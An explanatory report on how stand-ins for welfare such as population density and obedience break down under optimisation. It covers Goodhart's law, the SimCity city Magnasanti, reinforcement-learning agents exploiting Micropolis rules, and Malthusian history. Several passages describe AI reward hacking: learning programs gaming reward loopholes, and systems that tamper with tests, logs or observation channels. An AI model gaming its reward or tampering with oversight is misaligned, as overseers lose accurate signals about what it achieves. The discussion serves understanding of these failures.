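# Population density and behavioural compliance as targets: how stand-ins for human welfare fail under optimisation

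## What it means to optimise a stand-in for welfare

Welfare is how well people's lives go for them. Governments, hospitals, city planners and the builders of some machine-learning systems all try to promote it. They can't measure it directly, so they choose something countable that seems to rise and fall with it and try to raise that instead. Two such stand-ins are population density, the number of people per unit of area, and behavioural compliance, how far people's observed behaviour conforms to rules, instructions or expectations. On a fixed territory, raising density is the same as raising the headcount. Both measures carry some information about how people are doing, but either can go up while people's lives get worse, most easily when somebody is trying hard to raise it.

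### Welfare and the numbers that replace it

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering count, so a person who feels fine is doing fine, whatever produced the feeling. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or would want if she knew the facts. On this view, a false belief that her wishes have come true adds nothing. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and freedom, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them, so even a cheerful prisoner lacks something that is good for her.

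The choice between hedonist, desire-based and objective-list theories of welfare often makes no practical difference, since all three count terror and hunger against a life. It does matter when someone makes people placid rather than frightened. A drug that leaves a patient calm and mildly happy may do her no harm according to a hedonist, but a good deal of harm according to an objective-list theorist.

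The true objective is whatever the designer of a policy or program wants, such as human welfare. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that the designer uses in its place, as when schools use test scores to stand in for education. An optimiser is any person (such as a prison governor), institution or piece of software that searches for ways to raise a given number. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely the optimiser searches.

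Neth distinguishes several kinds of proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*. A subset proxy tracks some of the features that matter and ignores the rest. Another kind tracks the right features but weights them wrongly. A correlated proxy tracks something that matters little in itself but tends to occur alongside what does matter. Compliance is a correlated proxy for welfare, because doing as one is told does not in itself make anyone's life better. Density is usually a correlated proxy too. But for a planner who wants to maximise total welfare, which is headcount times average welfare, density is a subset proxy that leaves out the average.

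### Why density and compliance looked like good signs

The case for density rests on migration. Economists in the 1950s were puzzled by public goods, which are services such as police protection that the residents of a place share. Residents have reason to understate how much they want these services, in the hope of enjoying them without paying the tax. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, pointed out that households choose where to live. A family with children picks a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and another household picks a town with a municipal golf course. For Tiebout, "moving or failing to move" replaces the market test of willingness to buy. The idea became known as "voting with their feet," the phrase CSISS's *Charles M. Tiebout* uses in its summary of the paper.

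If many people move to a town, it probably offers something they want. This inference goes slightly beyond Tiebout, who was explaining how local spending could come to match residents' tastes and did not claim that crowded towns are happy. His model is an argument against maximising density. Each town in it has an optimum size, the number of residents at which it can supply its services at the lowest average cost, though he added that no alderman with any political sense would admit that his city was too big. The optimum exists because some resource is fixed, such as the length of the town's beach. If 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach and the town has 600, doubling the population leaves it 400 yards short.

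Inferring satisfaction from inflow also requires strong assumptions, which Tiebout listed. He assumed that people move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. He also assumed that jobs don't restrict where people live (he suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends) and that one town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours. He acknowledged that real people are not perfectly mobile or informed, and that the more it costs to move, the worse the match between what towns spend and what residents want. Later critics focused most on the assumption that residents are well informed. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) describes the resulting disagreement, in which areas with many municipalities do seem to supply services more efficiently, but there is also evidence of widespread ignorance among the residents whose choices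 should be producing that result.

Inferring welfare from a headcount depends on the assumption that people can move. Suppose that in a given year 95 of every 100 people who live well in a town stay there, compared with 60 of every 100 who live badly. Learning that someone stayed then multiplies the odds that she lives well by 95/60, or about 1.6. If the town locks its gates, everyone stays and the headcount rises, but the ratio becomes 100/100, so a person's presence is no longer evidence of how well she lives.

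Breaking a rule takes effort and joining a revolt is dangerous, so people with few grievances seldom do either. A governor who sees widespread compliance therefore has some reason to think that people find their treatment tolerable. But people also obey because they are afraid, drugged, or unaware that they could object, and to the governor their obedience looks much like contentment.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and press for change from within, which he called voice. Either response alerts the people in charge. In a slightly wider sense, exit includes refusal as well as departure, and people's presence or obedience is informative because they are able to leave or refuse. Hirschman also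 saw that the two responses can interfere with each other. Where leaving is easy, the most demanding members may go first and take their complaints with them. An organisation may therefore be quiet because its critics have left, so when people are free to leave, the number who stay is better evidence of their welfare than the absence of complaints.

### How to raise each number

An optimiser that wants more compliance, or more density, can work on people's reasons, on their options or on the record.

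| What the optimiser changes | To raise compliance | To raise density |
|---|---|---|
| People's reasons | Make the rule acceptable | Attract people by making the place better to live in |
| People's options | Coerce or sedate them | Keep them in, or produce more of them |
| The record | Stop logging breaches, or narrow the definition of one | Count absentees, or redraw the boundary |

Births don't fit well in the middle row. A newborn has not chosen this town over another, so population growth from births is not the kind of vote Tiebout had in mind. At most it is evidence about the parents, and only if they had a choice.

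Working on people's reasons is the only approach in the table that raises the metric by improving welfare, and it is usually the slow and expensive one. A good school takes years to build and a lock takes an afternoon to fit, yet both can add the same number of residents to the count. An optimiser that aims only to raise the count will choose whichever is quicker and cheaper, and the more widely it searches, the more likely it is to find the lock. This accounts for most of the trouble with proxy metrics, and it can happen without anyone intending harm.

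Even an appeal to people's reasons can go wrong, because a government can make a rule acceptable either by improving it or by influencing people until they stop minding it. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performativity" for systems that alter the world their data come from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the usual example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change its users' behaviour over time. A ministry with a good propaganda office is in the same position. It can raise compliance without threatening anyone, but it is unclear whether anybody is better off. This case is most difficult for those who define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, because the optimiser has changed the preferences.

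### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into the general problem through monetary policy. The British authorities changed how they managed money and credit in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy." The 1984 text reprints a paper that Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank lists that paper as the first to mention what became Goodhart's law: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes."

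In a recollection that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart called his law a humorous, throwaway line. He was responding to the events of the 1970s. The oil shock and high inflation could be expected to weaken the old relationships between money and the economy, but these seemed to break down most for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. There is some support for this outside Britain. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank discussion paper, reports that Andersen (1985) compared developed economies and found that in each country the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones. McIntyre (2000) gives the usual explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset, so when the authorities control one kind of money, business moves into another.

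The sentence most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, whose blunter version, quoted in *Building less-flawed metrics*, is that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure." According to *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, who deserves the credit is disputed, and the social scientist Donald Campbell has a strong claim.

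Goodhart was describing a correlation that a policymaker tries to exploit, while Strathern's broader version of his law covers anything that anyone aims at. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, which quotes both, attributes the effect to changes in behaviour by both the people who use the measure and the people being measured once the measure matters. The broader version is the useful one here, so this report takes Goodhart's law to be the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people use it as a target.

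Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though people often quote it as a certainty. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's six-hour target for emergency departments, notes that the studies that found perverse effects from health targets also found real improvements. It also explains how the six-hour target could go wrong. The aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, and nobody wanted every patient to wait six hours, but the target as written did not distinguish between these outcomes.

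### Four ways for the link to break

A measure can stop tracking what it stands in for in several ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them by mechanism. In the paper's model, a regulator cannot see the goal, G, and so accepts only states of the world in which the metric, M, is at least some threshold c. Raising c is one way to apply optimisation pressure.

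In *regressional* Goodhart the metric is the goal plus noise, M = G + ε, and whoever selects for high M selects for high ε too. The densest towns on a ministry's list are there partly because life in them is good and partly because somebody drew their boundaries tightly round the centre. No inexact metric escapes this, but it is the mildest of the four. When the noise follows a normal distribution, high-M towns are still better than average, only less so than their scores suggest, and a regulator who knows roughly how noisy the metric is can discount for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat. (If extreme errors are common enough, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows, the relation can turn negative among the top scores.)

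*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the stand-in and welfare. Among ordinary towns the denser ones may well be more pleasant, but we can't infer that a town twenty times as dense as any of them would be pleasant too. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible causes. The regulator may have fitted too simple a curve to too narrow a range, or the relationship may change past some point, as it would when Tiebout's beach fills up. *Embedded Agency* compares the extremal case to extrapolation and the regressional case to interpolation, and adds that a sharp change of behaviour is hard to predict.

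Both of those failures can happen when a regulator only chooses among states of the world, but *causal* Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene. For example, good jobs draw people to a town, so density rises with welfare. If the council then closes the road out, it raises density without adding jobs. This kind of failure can occur even when the regulator understands the system, just as someone who understands wind perfectly will still change it by building many windmills in one place.

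*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. For example, if a ministry pays each town per resident, a mayor might register cousins who live elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people farmed cobras to collect the money. They also include Campbell's law in this category. It holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt both the indicator and the process it is meant to monitor.

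The categories overlap in practice. A governor who closes the road because their salary depends on the headcount produces both a causal and an adversarial failure. The categories are also modern, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that they do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally described. They are useful for diagnosing a failure before choosing a remedy, since better statistics help with noise but not with a closed road.

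### Extreme states and false records

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated objective without achieving what its designer intended. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) applies the term to AI systems, but people can do it too, as the cobra farmers did. When the objective is a reward function, the rule that gives a learning system its score for each state or outcome, researchers usually call it reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the reward that developers want and r̃ for the one they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a system towards outputs that maximise r̃ while degrading r*, which excludes systems that do badly on both because they are incompetent.

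Gaming a measure can mean finding a real but extreme state of the world that scores well, or falsifying the measurement while leaving the world unchanged. A town can raise its recorded density by cramming ten families into every house or by inventing nine of the ten. An honest census would confirm the first increase but not the second. Machine-learning writers make a similar distinction. Wang and colleagues separate systems that exaggerate whatever features earn a high score from systems that tamper with the tests, the logs or the channels people use to observe them, and Neth reserves the word wireheading for agents that manipulate their own reward signal.

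A forged record and a real extreme have to be detected in different ways. An auditor can catch a forgery by comparing the record with what it describes, but this doesn't work for a real extreme, because the record is correct. Someone then has to assess welfare in another way, such as asking the residents, looking at how long they live, or opening the gate and seeing who leaves. Sedation produces a real extreme, because a drugged man is quiet and the attendant who records that he caused no trouble is telling the truth.

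Some tricks fall in between. If a mayor buses in visitors for census night, the count is accurate for who slept in the town but not for who lives there, so whether this is forgery depends on which the census was meant to count.

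## SimCity players who maximise population

A city-building game counts its own residents, so the population figure is correct by definition and players cannot inflate it with visitors. In the SimCity series, which Will Wright created and Maxis launched in 1989, the player is mayor of a town on a square map. The player zones land for housing, shops or industry, supplies power and transport, sets taxes, and waits to see whether simulated residents, called Sims, move in.

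The games have no final goal, so players pick their own, and population is the obvious one. The figure is always on the screen, and in the Super Nintendo edition the last reward arrives at 500,000 residents, according to Quast's *a perfect simcity*. The games also include something close to Tiebout's argument about voting with one's feet. *Games PC SIM CITY 3000 User Manual* warns new mayors that Sims who don't find what they want will leave for another city, and that a tax rise may be enough to make them go. A town that fills up must therefore be offering something Sims look for, but the programmers decided what that is when they wrote the rules for moving in and out. A player who learns those rules can satisfy them and ignore everything else.

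### Magnasanti

Vincent Ocasla was a 22-year-old architecture student in the Philippines when his video of a SimCity 3000 city, Magnasanti, spread online in 2010. Ubergizmo's *Sim City Population Clocked At Six Million* (2010) repeated his claim that the city had 6,005,407 residents and no crime, congestion, water pollution or abandoned buildings.

According to The Outline's *You can't beat an unwinnable game, but you can break it*, he began planning in 2006, filling graph paper with calculations, and finished in 2009. Two earlier cities, Armadasanti and Parasanti, had fallen short of what he wanted. In an interview, Vice's *The Totalitarian Buddhist Who Beat Sim City*, he said he worked through a long series of experiments in the game, building a large city to test an idea, taking notes and devising the next test. The theory alone took a year and a half of spare time, which suggests that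 one patient person can apply a lot of optimisation pressure.

Consumerist's *How SimCity Teaches Us The Pinnacle Of Urban Planning Is A Totalitarian Death State* (2010) describes the city that Ocasla's search produced, Magnasanti, as four grids of identical 12 × 12 blocks, with everyone's workplace within walking distance. The city has subways but no roads, so traffic jams can't raise its congestion figure. Ocasla told Vice that Sims had no need to leave their own block, because anywhere else they went would be the same.

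The figures in circulation left out all of Magnasanti's problems, which Ocasla himself listed as suffocating air pollution, high unemployment, and no schools, hospitals or fire stations. Sims also die young, though accounts differ on the age. Vice's interviewer read the city's graphs as showing that nobody lives past 50, while The Outline reports that no resident is over 55. Ocasla's answer to the interviewer was about life expectancy, which is an average, so the graph may have shown an average of around 50, with some Sims living longer.

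He said that health "was not a priority, relative to the main objective." He could have passed several health ordinances that would have lengthened lives, but decided against them for what he called practical reasons. He concluded that anyone who concentrates on one objective may end up neglecting or sacrificing other important things, and compared this to treating profit as the absolute goal and ignoring the social and environmental consequences.

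Some of these losses follow more directly from the objective than others. A school or hospital takes up land that could hold housing, so a player who wants only residents has a reason to leave it out, unless it draws in more people than it displaces. An ordinance takes up no land. It may cost money, but Ocasla didn't say that it would have reduced his city's population. Magnasanti therefore shows that a city can hold six million Sims even when their lives are short, but not that their lives had to be short for it to reach that population.

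Ocasla also wanted the result to be ugly. He told Vice that he meant to magnify the ambitions of dictators, ruling elites and social engineers. He was inspired by the experimental documentary *Koyaanisqatsi*, and he based the layout on the Buddhist wheel of life and death to suggest people trapped for ever. MoMA's *Magnasanti (Vincent Ocasla)* (2014) likewise presents the city as a study of how an optimised SimCity slides into dystopia. Ocasla was not a typical planner, because he set out to condemn single-minded planning and had no reason to spare his Sims even where doing so would not have lowered the population. He is also the source of the claim that six million is the absolute maximum.

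One reader commenting on the MoMA post thought the game too unlike real life for Magnasanti to offer much insight into mass politics or urban planning. That seems right about real cities. The case is more useful as a record of a search, in which a careful optimiser found a city that scores extremely well on population but has failures visible only in the other graphs.

### Why nobody in Magnasanti rebels

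Magnasanti does well on obedience too. Ocasla said that a "hyper-efficient police state" keeps the Sims under control, and that they have tolerated it for 50,000 simulated years without a revolution. The lack of a revolution is evidence of obedience only if the game gives Sims a way to object.

According to the manual for a later edition, *Games PC SIM CITY 3000 UNLIMTED User Manual*, unhappy Sims can "unelect" the mayor or move to another community. They can also riot, and VinnyVideo's player's guide, *SimCity 3000*, advises mayors to prevent this by reducing unemployment and prison overcrowding. These are rough counterparts of what Hirschman called exit and voice, so the lack of revolt in Magnasanti is not simply due to the game leaving revolts out.

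However, a mayor can stop riots simply by building police stations. According to Fandom's player-written SimCity wiki, riots are very rare even in badly run cities, they don't break out within a police station's radius, and a new station disperses any riot already under way. The wiki covers the whole series and often doesn't specify which game a rule belongs to, so some of this may not apply to SimCity 3000. If it does, Magnasanti's unemployment makes riots more likely but its police coverage prevents them, regardless of how well the Sims live.

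VinnyVideo explains that a mayor who gives the police too much money will be accused of oppression, but one who builds more stations on smaller budgets gets wider coverage and no accusations. The accusations therefore depend on funding rather than on how much policing people live under. Whether or not Ocasla used this trick, the obedience he reported comes partly from his own choices and partly from rules that make police coverage and public order nearly the same thing. When he described the Sims as "mind-controlled" in his interview, he was interpreting a game that showed little sign of unrest.

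The lack of migration is also no evidence that life in Magnasanti is tolerable. Ocasla told Vice that nobody was moving in or out. If six million people chose to stay in a real town they were free to leave, that would be good evidence that life there was tolerable. But the Sims stay because Ocasla found a combination of conditions under which the game's rules no longer move them out, despite the bad air, unemployment and missing schools.

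### A learning program plays for population

Because Ocasla wanted to make a point about dictators, it is unclear how much of Magnasanti came from the objective and how much from the artist. A learning program has no message to convey. *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1 and Conway's Game of Life* (Earle, 2019) introduced gym-city, software that lets programs play the original SimCity by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more.

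The city runs on Micropolis, an open-source version of the 1989 game. At each step the program takes the whole map as input and places one structure, the simulation advances by 100 ticks, and the program receives a reward equal to the city's population plus a bonus for the number of different types of populated zone. Earle gave it practically unlimited funds and no control over taxes or service budgets, so it could raise the reward only by choosing what to build and where. Most of the training took place on an empty patch of 16 × 16 tiles, because on smaller patches the program demolished its own buildings too often to reach its first success by chance.

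Earle wanted to simulate urban growth and to find out whether strategies that a program learns on a small map carry over to a larger one. He was not using population as a stand-in for residents' happiness, so nothing the program did counts as cheating on welfare. The experiment still shows what maximising population produces when no one is aiming for a dystopia.

Early in training, programs would place a single nuclear power plant in a field of connected housing. Power passes from one zone to the next, so this layout brings in residents quickly, but only at low density, and patches of housing kept filling and emptying. The layout is a local optimum, meaning that small changes tend to make it worse even though a very different layout would do better. Programs normally kept using it for a long time. Earle found that a human player could shorten this period by constantly putting roads next to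 the housing during training. The software treated the player's moves as the program's own, and the programs that had this help seemed to learn sooner than the rest.

In the simulation, when a player puts one tile of road beside a housing zone, the low-rise buildings almost always give way to high-rise ones, even if the tile touches no other road. Connected roads attract traffic, which creates pollution, and pollution holds back development. The trained programs scattered short dead ends across the map, so most zones had a road tile next to them and the roads carried hardly any traffic.

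Earle wrote that the roads "somehow" avoid attracting cars. Quast's study of the Micropolis source code offers a likely explanation. To decide whether a residential or industrial zone should grow, the engine only checks the twelve tiles around it for road or rail. For a commercial zone, a vehicle must set out and get next to a developed tile within 30 steps, but the zone's own tiles count, so a short loop of track is enough.

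In Micropolis, the road tile is itself a proxy for being able to get somewhere. It works well in an ordinary player's town, because people lay roads to connect places. The program placed road tiles that didn't take residents anywhere, and raised the population by exploiting the weak measure of access that the game's designers had chosen thirty years earlier. Someone who checks only whether the population figure is accurate will miss this, because the high-rise blocks really are full.

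In a follow-up experiment, *Learning Controllable Content Generators* (Earle, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) trained programs to reach a chosen number of residents, rewarding every edit that brought the city closer to it. To reach the highest targets, the program packed housing around one power plant, scattered disconnected road tiles among the homes and built no shops or factories. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one had no bonus for variety. The experiments also differ in other ways, but a program has no incentive to provide jobs that don't increase its reward. Its cities also grew more alike as the target rose, until they followed only a handful of layouts. The researchers attribute this partly to the order in which the program learned things and partly to geometry, since a map with no space to waste allows fewer arrangements. Magnasanti's identical blocks may reflect the same pressure.

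Rewarding contentment directly did not remove the problem. In the same paper, Earle and colleagues trained a program to control guests' happiness in a simulated theme park. To maximise it, the program crowded food and drink stalls around the entrance, where guests bought something whenever they grew hungry or thirsty and became happier with each purchase. The program was raising a variable called happiness, which sounds much closer to welfare than a headcount does but could be raised most easily by selling snacks.

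The gym-city programs kept populations stable on small maps, but on large ones they failed to manage demand and the population swung violently. Earle shows a 32 × 32 city, built by a program trained on 16 × 16 maps, that alternates between crowded and abandoned. (A human player had intervened a little, deleting power plants to make the program explore.) These swings are a failure of skill rather than gaming, since the reward collapses along with the city. They still expose a gap in the reward. Because it adds up population step by step, a city that fills and empties can earn as much as a smaller one that keeps its residents.

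### Population, score and approval in Hallucinating Splines

Language models now play too. Hallucinating Splines' *AI Mayors Take Office* introduces a website, founded in 2026, where AI systems run cities in a JavaScript version of Micropolis. A model receives the state of its city as data and sends back commands, such as to zone land or change the tax rate. The site ranks the results on a leaderboard.

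One of the numbers it publishes is population. Hallucinating Splines' *Citizen Inquiries*, the project's list of questions and answers, warns that this is "not a headcount" and gives the formula:

population = (R + 8 × (C + I)) × 20

SimCity calculates a town's published population by adding its residential population to eight times its combined commercial and industrial populations, all in the engine's own units, and multiplying the total by 20. A housing town with 1,000 residential units and 100 commercial and industrial units combined would have a published population of (1,000 + 800) × 20 = 36,000. A factory town with 500 residential units and 200 of the other two kinds combined would have (500 + 1,600) × 20 = 42,000, which is one-sixth higher even though the town has half as many residents.

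The eight looks like a bias towards factories, but it may be a conversion between units. In Quast's account of the engine, the unemployment formula contains the same number:

unemployment = (R / (8 × jobs) − 1) × 255

This equals zero when R is eight times the number of jobs, so the engine seems to match one unit of commerce or industry with eight units of housing. Hallucinating Splines says that a fully developed industrial zone contributes far more to the population than a residential one. This is true per unit, but may not be true per zone if a block of flats holds many more units than a factory. Even on the more charitable reading, the formula measures how developed a city is, so a higher result doesn't mean that more people live there.

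The site also gives each city a score from 0 to 1,000. The engine adds up seven problems, which are crime, pollution, housing costs, taxes, traffic, unemployment and fire, and converts the total:

score before adjustments = (250 − min(total / 3, 250)) × 4

A total of 300 gives 300 / 3 = 100, and (250 − 100) × 4 = 600. The engine then deducts 15 per cent for each type of zone that has reached its cap on demand, as housing does above 500 units if the city has no stadium. It deducts up to 10 per cent each for underfunding the police and the fire service, and makes further deductions for problems such as unpowered zones and neglected roads. Population growth raises the score and decline lowers it. Finally, the engine averages the result with the previous score, which starts at 500, so a new city that keeps earning 600 after deductions will show 550 and then 575.

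The engine calculates approval by simulating a poll of 100 voters. For each voter, it draws a random number from 0 to 999 and records a yes if the city's score is higher. A score of 600 therefore produces about 60 yes votes, give or take about five. The voters have no homes, jobs or opinions that could affect the result, so approval is the score with random noise added, and a mayor can't use it to find out whether the score is missing something.

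None of the seven problems in the score concerns health, schooling or length of life, so a mayor could repeat most of Magnasanti's neglect without directly losing points. The housing term rises with land value, so making a district more desirable counts partly as a problem. Because crime, pollution and traffic are entered as city-wide averages, comfortable districts can hide a miserable one.

In the worked example, the factory town also gets a higher score. Unemployment in the housing town is (1,000 / 800 − 1) × 255, or about 64. In the factory town it is (500 / 1,600 − 1) × 255, or about −175. Hallucinating Splines gives every problem a range of 0 to 255, which would raise the factory town's figure to zero, whereas Quast found no lower limit in the original code. If everything else is equal, the factory town scores about 85 points higher with the limit and about 319 higher without it. The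 game could therefore show a larger population, a better score and more satisfied voters for a city that had lost half its residents.

The formulas permit that result, but it may not last in play. The engine includes employment in its demand calculation, so a town with far more jobs than workers should attract newcomers unless its mayor zones no land for them. There is also little sign that language models have tried it. When the site listed 1,468 cities, their combined population was 26,452,820, or about 18,000 each, far below what a determined optimiser can reach.

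It is partly uncertain how closely the site follows the original engine, because Quast read the Micropolis code and not the site's version. His account and the project's agree on the seven problems and on the penalties for a missing stadium, airport or seaport. They disagree on the limits, since by his reading traffic alone can contribute 576 points. The population formula comes from the project's own description, and Quast doesn't discuss it.

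### Cities built for score and cities built for headcount

Quast has tested the engine harder than the language models appear to have. He used gym-city's connection to Micropolis to design cities by algorithm, and published ten, five with a high score and five with a high population. The last row below applies the voting rule to his scores.

| | Five cities built for score | Five cities built for population |
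|---|---|---|
| Population | 12,400–18,400 | 670,950–709,405 |
| Score | 937–949.5 | 458.5–525 |
| Average crime | 13–22 | 116–219 |
| Average pollution | 30–41 | 168–179 |
| Expected yes votes out of 100 | 94–95 | 46–53 |

In cities run on the same engine, searching for high population and searching for high score led to results about as far apart as possible. These ten cities come from the two extremes, so they don't show how population relates to problems in ordinary cities. There, more residents and fewer problems might well go together, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

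The high-scoring cities are not good places to live either. None has a fire service and four of the five have no police. The score falls when a mayor underfunds a department, but a city without the department avoids that penalty, and the savings allow a tax rate of 1 per cent. The mayor also keeps the city small, because growth would create demand for an airport and a seaport, both of which pollute. Jobs outnumber workers so heavily that unemployment is between −93 and −99. By Quast's calculation, this adds about 128 points to the score, more than any other term. If his population figures follow the formula on the site, only about 6,400 of the 16,560 people in his best city come from housing.

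Players can raise part of the score just by changing which parts of the map the engine averages over. The engine averages crime over the squares that contain something built, and a park fountain counts as built. Quast put fountains on land where nobody lives, which took 33 points off the crime term without making any resident safer. The engine averages pollution over polluted blocks only, so a mayor can lower the average by letting a little pollution drift onto clean blocks, even though this makes more of the map dirty.

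Players who maximise population build cities that are crowded, polluted and full of crime, because the population count doesn't measure how well residents live. A mayor who pursues the score instead does best by keeping people away, since the score doesn't count residents. Quast points out that this is an old result in simulated cities. Jay Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969), which writers often name as an influence on SimCity, favoured cutting the supply of housing, and Forrester argued in 1971 that a shortage would let a city's economy revive without "being inundated by rising population." In *The Sumerian Game*, a 1963 forerunner of the genre, the best strategy Quast could find was to keep 3 per cent of the population starving.

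## Population density as a measure of prosperity

Economic historians have often used population density as a sign of prosperity because nobody recorded average incomes for most of the world before the nineteenth century, and rough population estimates are far easier to find. A SimCity player, by contrast, can look up unemployment and pollution at any time.

### Why historians count heads

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002), in *Reversal of Fortune*, asked whether the colonised places that were rich in 1500 are still rich. Their main measure of early prosperity was the share of the population living in towns of more than 5,000 people. Townspeople don't grow their own food, so a large town needs farms with a surplus and a way to transport it. But they had usable town figures for only 41 former colonies, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa. They had population estimates for 91, so they used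 people per unit of arable land as a second measure, arguing that before industrialisation only a fairly prosperous area could feed a dense population.

In "Reversal of Fortune" (2002), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson found that former colonies that were more densely populated in 1500 tend to be poorer today, with 10 per cent more density associated with about 4 per cent less income per head. They attribute this to the institutions that colonisers chose. Europeans could tax a dense population or force it to work in mines and on plantations, so they set up or kept institutions for extracting wealth from it. Where few people lived, Europeans settled in large numbers and created secure property rights. If this is right, high density put people in danger because it made them valuable to whoever ruled the territory.

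Acemoglu and colleagues used "prosperity" to mean output per inhabitant, and said they did not mean "the welfare of the masses." Most town dwellers of the period were poor and died young. The reversal also concerns places rather than peoples. North America and New Zealand became rich, but many of their native people did not survive colonialism.

Critics have also disputed the figures. *Reversal of Fortune* relies on population per unit of arable land, and *The reversal of fortune thesis reconsidered* argues that it measures arable land incorrectly. Using a different set of town figures that covers more places, the same critics find a positive correlation between early and modern prosperity, though it is too weak to rule out chance.

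Even with better land data, density would be an ambiguous measure. A valley may be crowded because its soil is rich, or it may hold more people than its soil can comfortably feed, in which case its people are poor. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged this. On a strict reading of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who published his theory of population in 1798, every society ends up at subsistence, so density measures total income but not income per head. They thought that reading extreme, because there is evidence of lasting income differences between regions well before modern times.

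### The Malthusian mechanism

Malthus's argument needs only two assumptions. When people are better off, more of their children survive to adulthood, and when more people work the same land, each of them produces less. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put this into equations. Income per worker is

y = (AX / L)^α

where X is the amount of land, A is the level of technology (including soil quality), L is the number of workers and α is a number between 0 and 1. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so each adult raises

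n = γy / ρ

children. In the model a child has one parent, so the population holds steady when n = 1, which happens when y = ρ/γ. Neither land nor technology appears in that expression. Better farming has no effect on long-run income, but long-run density is proportional to A.

A made-up example shows how the gain disappears. Suppose α is one half, ρ/γ is 1, and AX starts at 100. The population rests at 100 workers, each with an income of 1. A new plough then raises AX to 400. Income doubles to 2, and each adult raises two children. The next generation has 200 workers earning 1.41 each, the one after has 283 earning 1.19, and the one after that has 336 earning 1.09. These early generations live better than their ancestors did, and the "temporary" gain can last several lifetimes, but eventually there are 400 workers, four times as many as before the plough, each earning 1 again.

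The mechanism also works in reverse. Ashraf and Galor give the example of the Black Death, which reduced the population and so raised the survivors' income until the population recovered. In the made-up economy, a plague that killed half of the 400 workers would raise the income of the rest from 1 to 1.41. Anyone judging prosperity by density would record a collapse and miss this gain entirely. The plague was still a catastrophe for the people it killed, so density isn't simply an inverse measure of welfare.

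### Testing Malthus

If Malthus was right, places with better land or technology in the past should have had more people, but not richer people. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used Angus Maddison's estimates of income per head and the same population estimates as Acemoglu and colleagues, but divided population by total land area rather than arable land.

Technology was difficult to measure because a dense population may produce more inventions, so a correlation would not show which caused which. Ashraf and Galor used the number of years since people in each country took up farming, because an early start gave a society a lead in writing, metalwork and transport. They then estimated how density and income varied with this number and with land quality, allowing for latitude, access to water and continent. The table gives the percentage change in density and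 income associated with a 1 per cent increase in years since the start of farming or in land quality.

| Year | Countries | Head start: density | Head start: income | Land: density | Land: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All six density estimates, but none of the income estimates, are statistically distinguishable from zero. They had density figures for many more countries than income figures, so they could also estimate the effect on density using only the part of the head start that came from the wild plants and animals available for domestication in prehistory. This raised the estimate for 1500 from 1.39 to 2.08 in a sample of 96 countries. There were too few income figures to do the same for income.

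The density result is solid, but the income result is weaker than it looks, because failing to find an effect in 31 countries does not mean that there is none. Given the margin of error, the estimate of 0.16 for 1500 could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, and all three head-start estimates are positive. The test would also be circular if Maddison had filled gaps in his income series by assuming that Malthus was right. Maddison indicated that he had not, and Ashraf and Galor got broadly similar results when they gave more weight to the countries with more income data.

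The two teams interpreted the same population figures differently. Acemoglu and colleagues thought a dense region in 1500 probably had a high income per head. Ashraf and Galor thought it had good land and an early start in farming, and that its people were probably about as poor as people elsewhere. The second interpretation has more direct evidence, since Ashraf and Galor compared density with income estimates for the period, whereas much of the case for the first rests on town sizes. Under either interpretation, density before industrialisation was a fair guide to how much a territory could produce. Rulers who wanted taxes and soldiers had good reason to care about that, but it is much less clear that their subjects did.

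### Where headcount and welfare part

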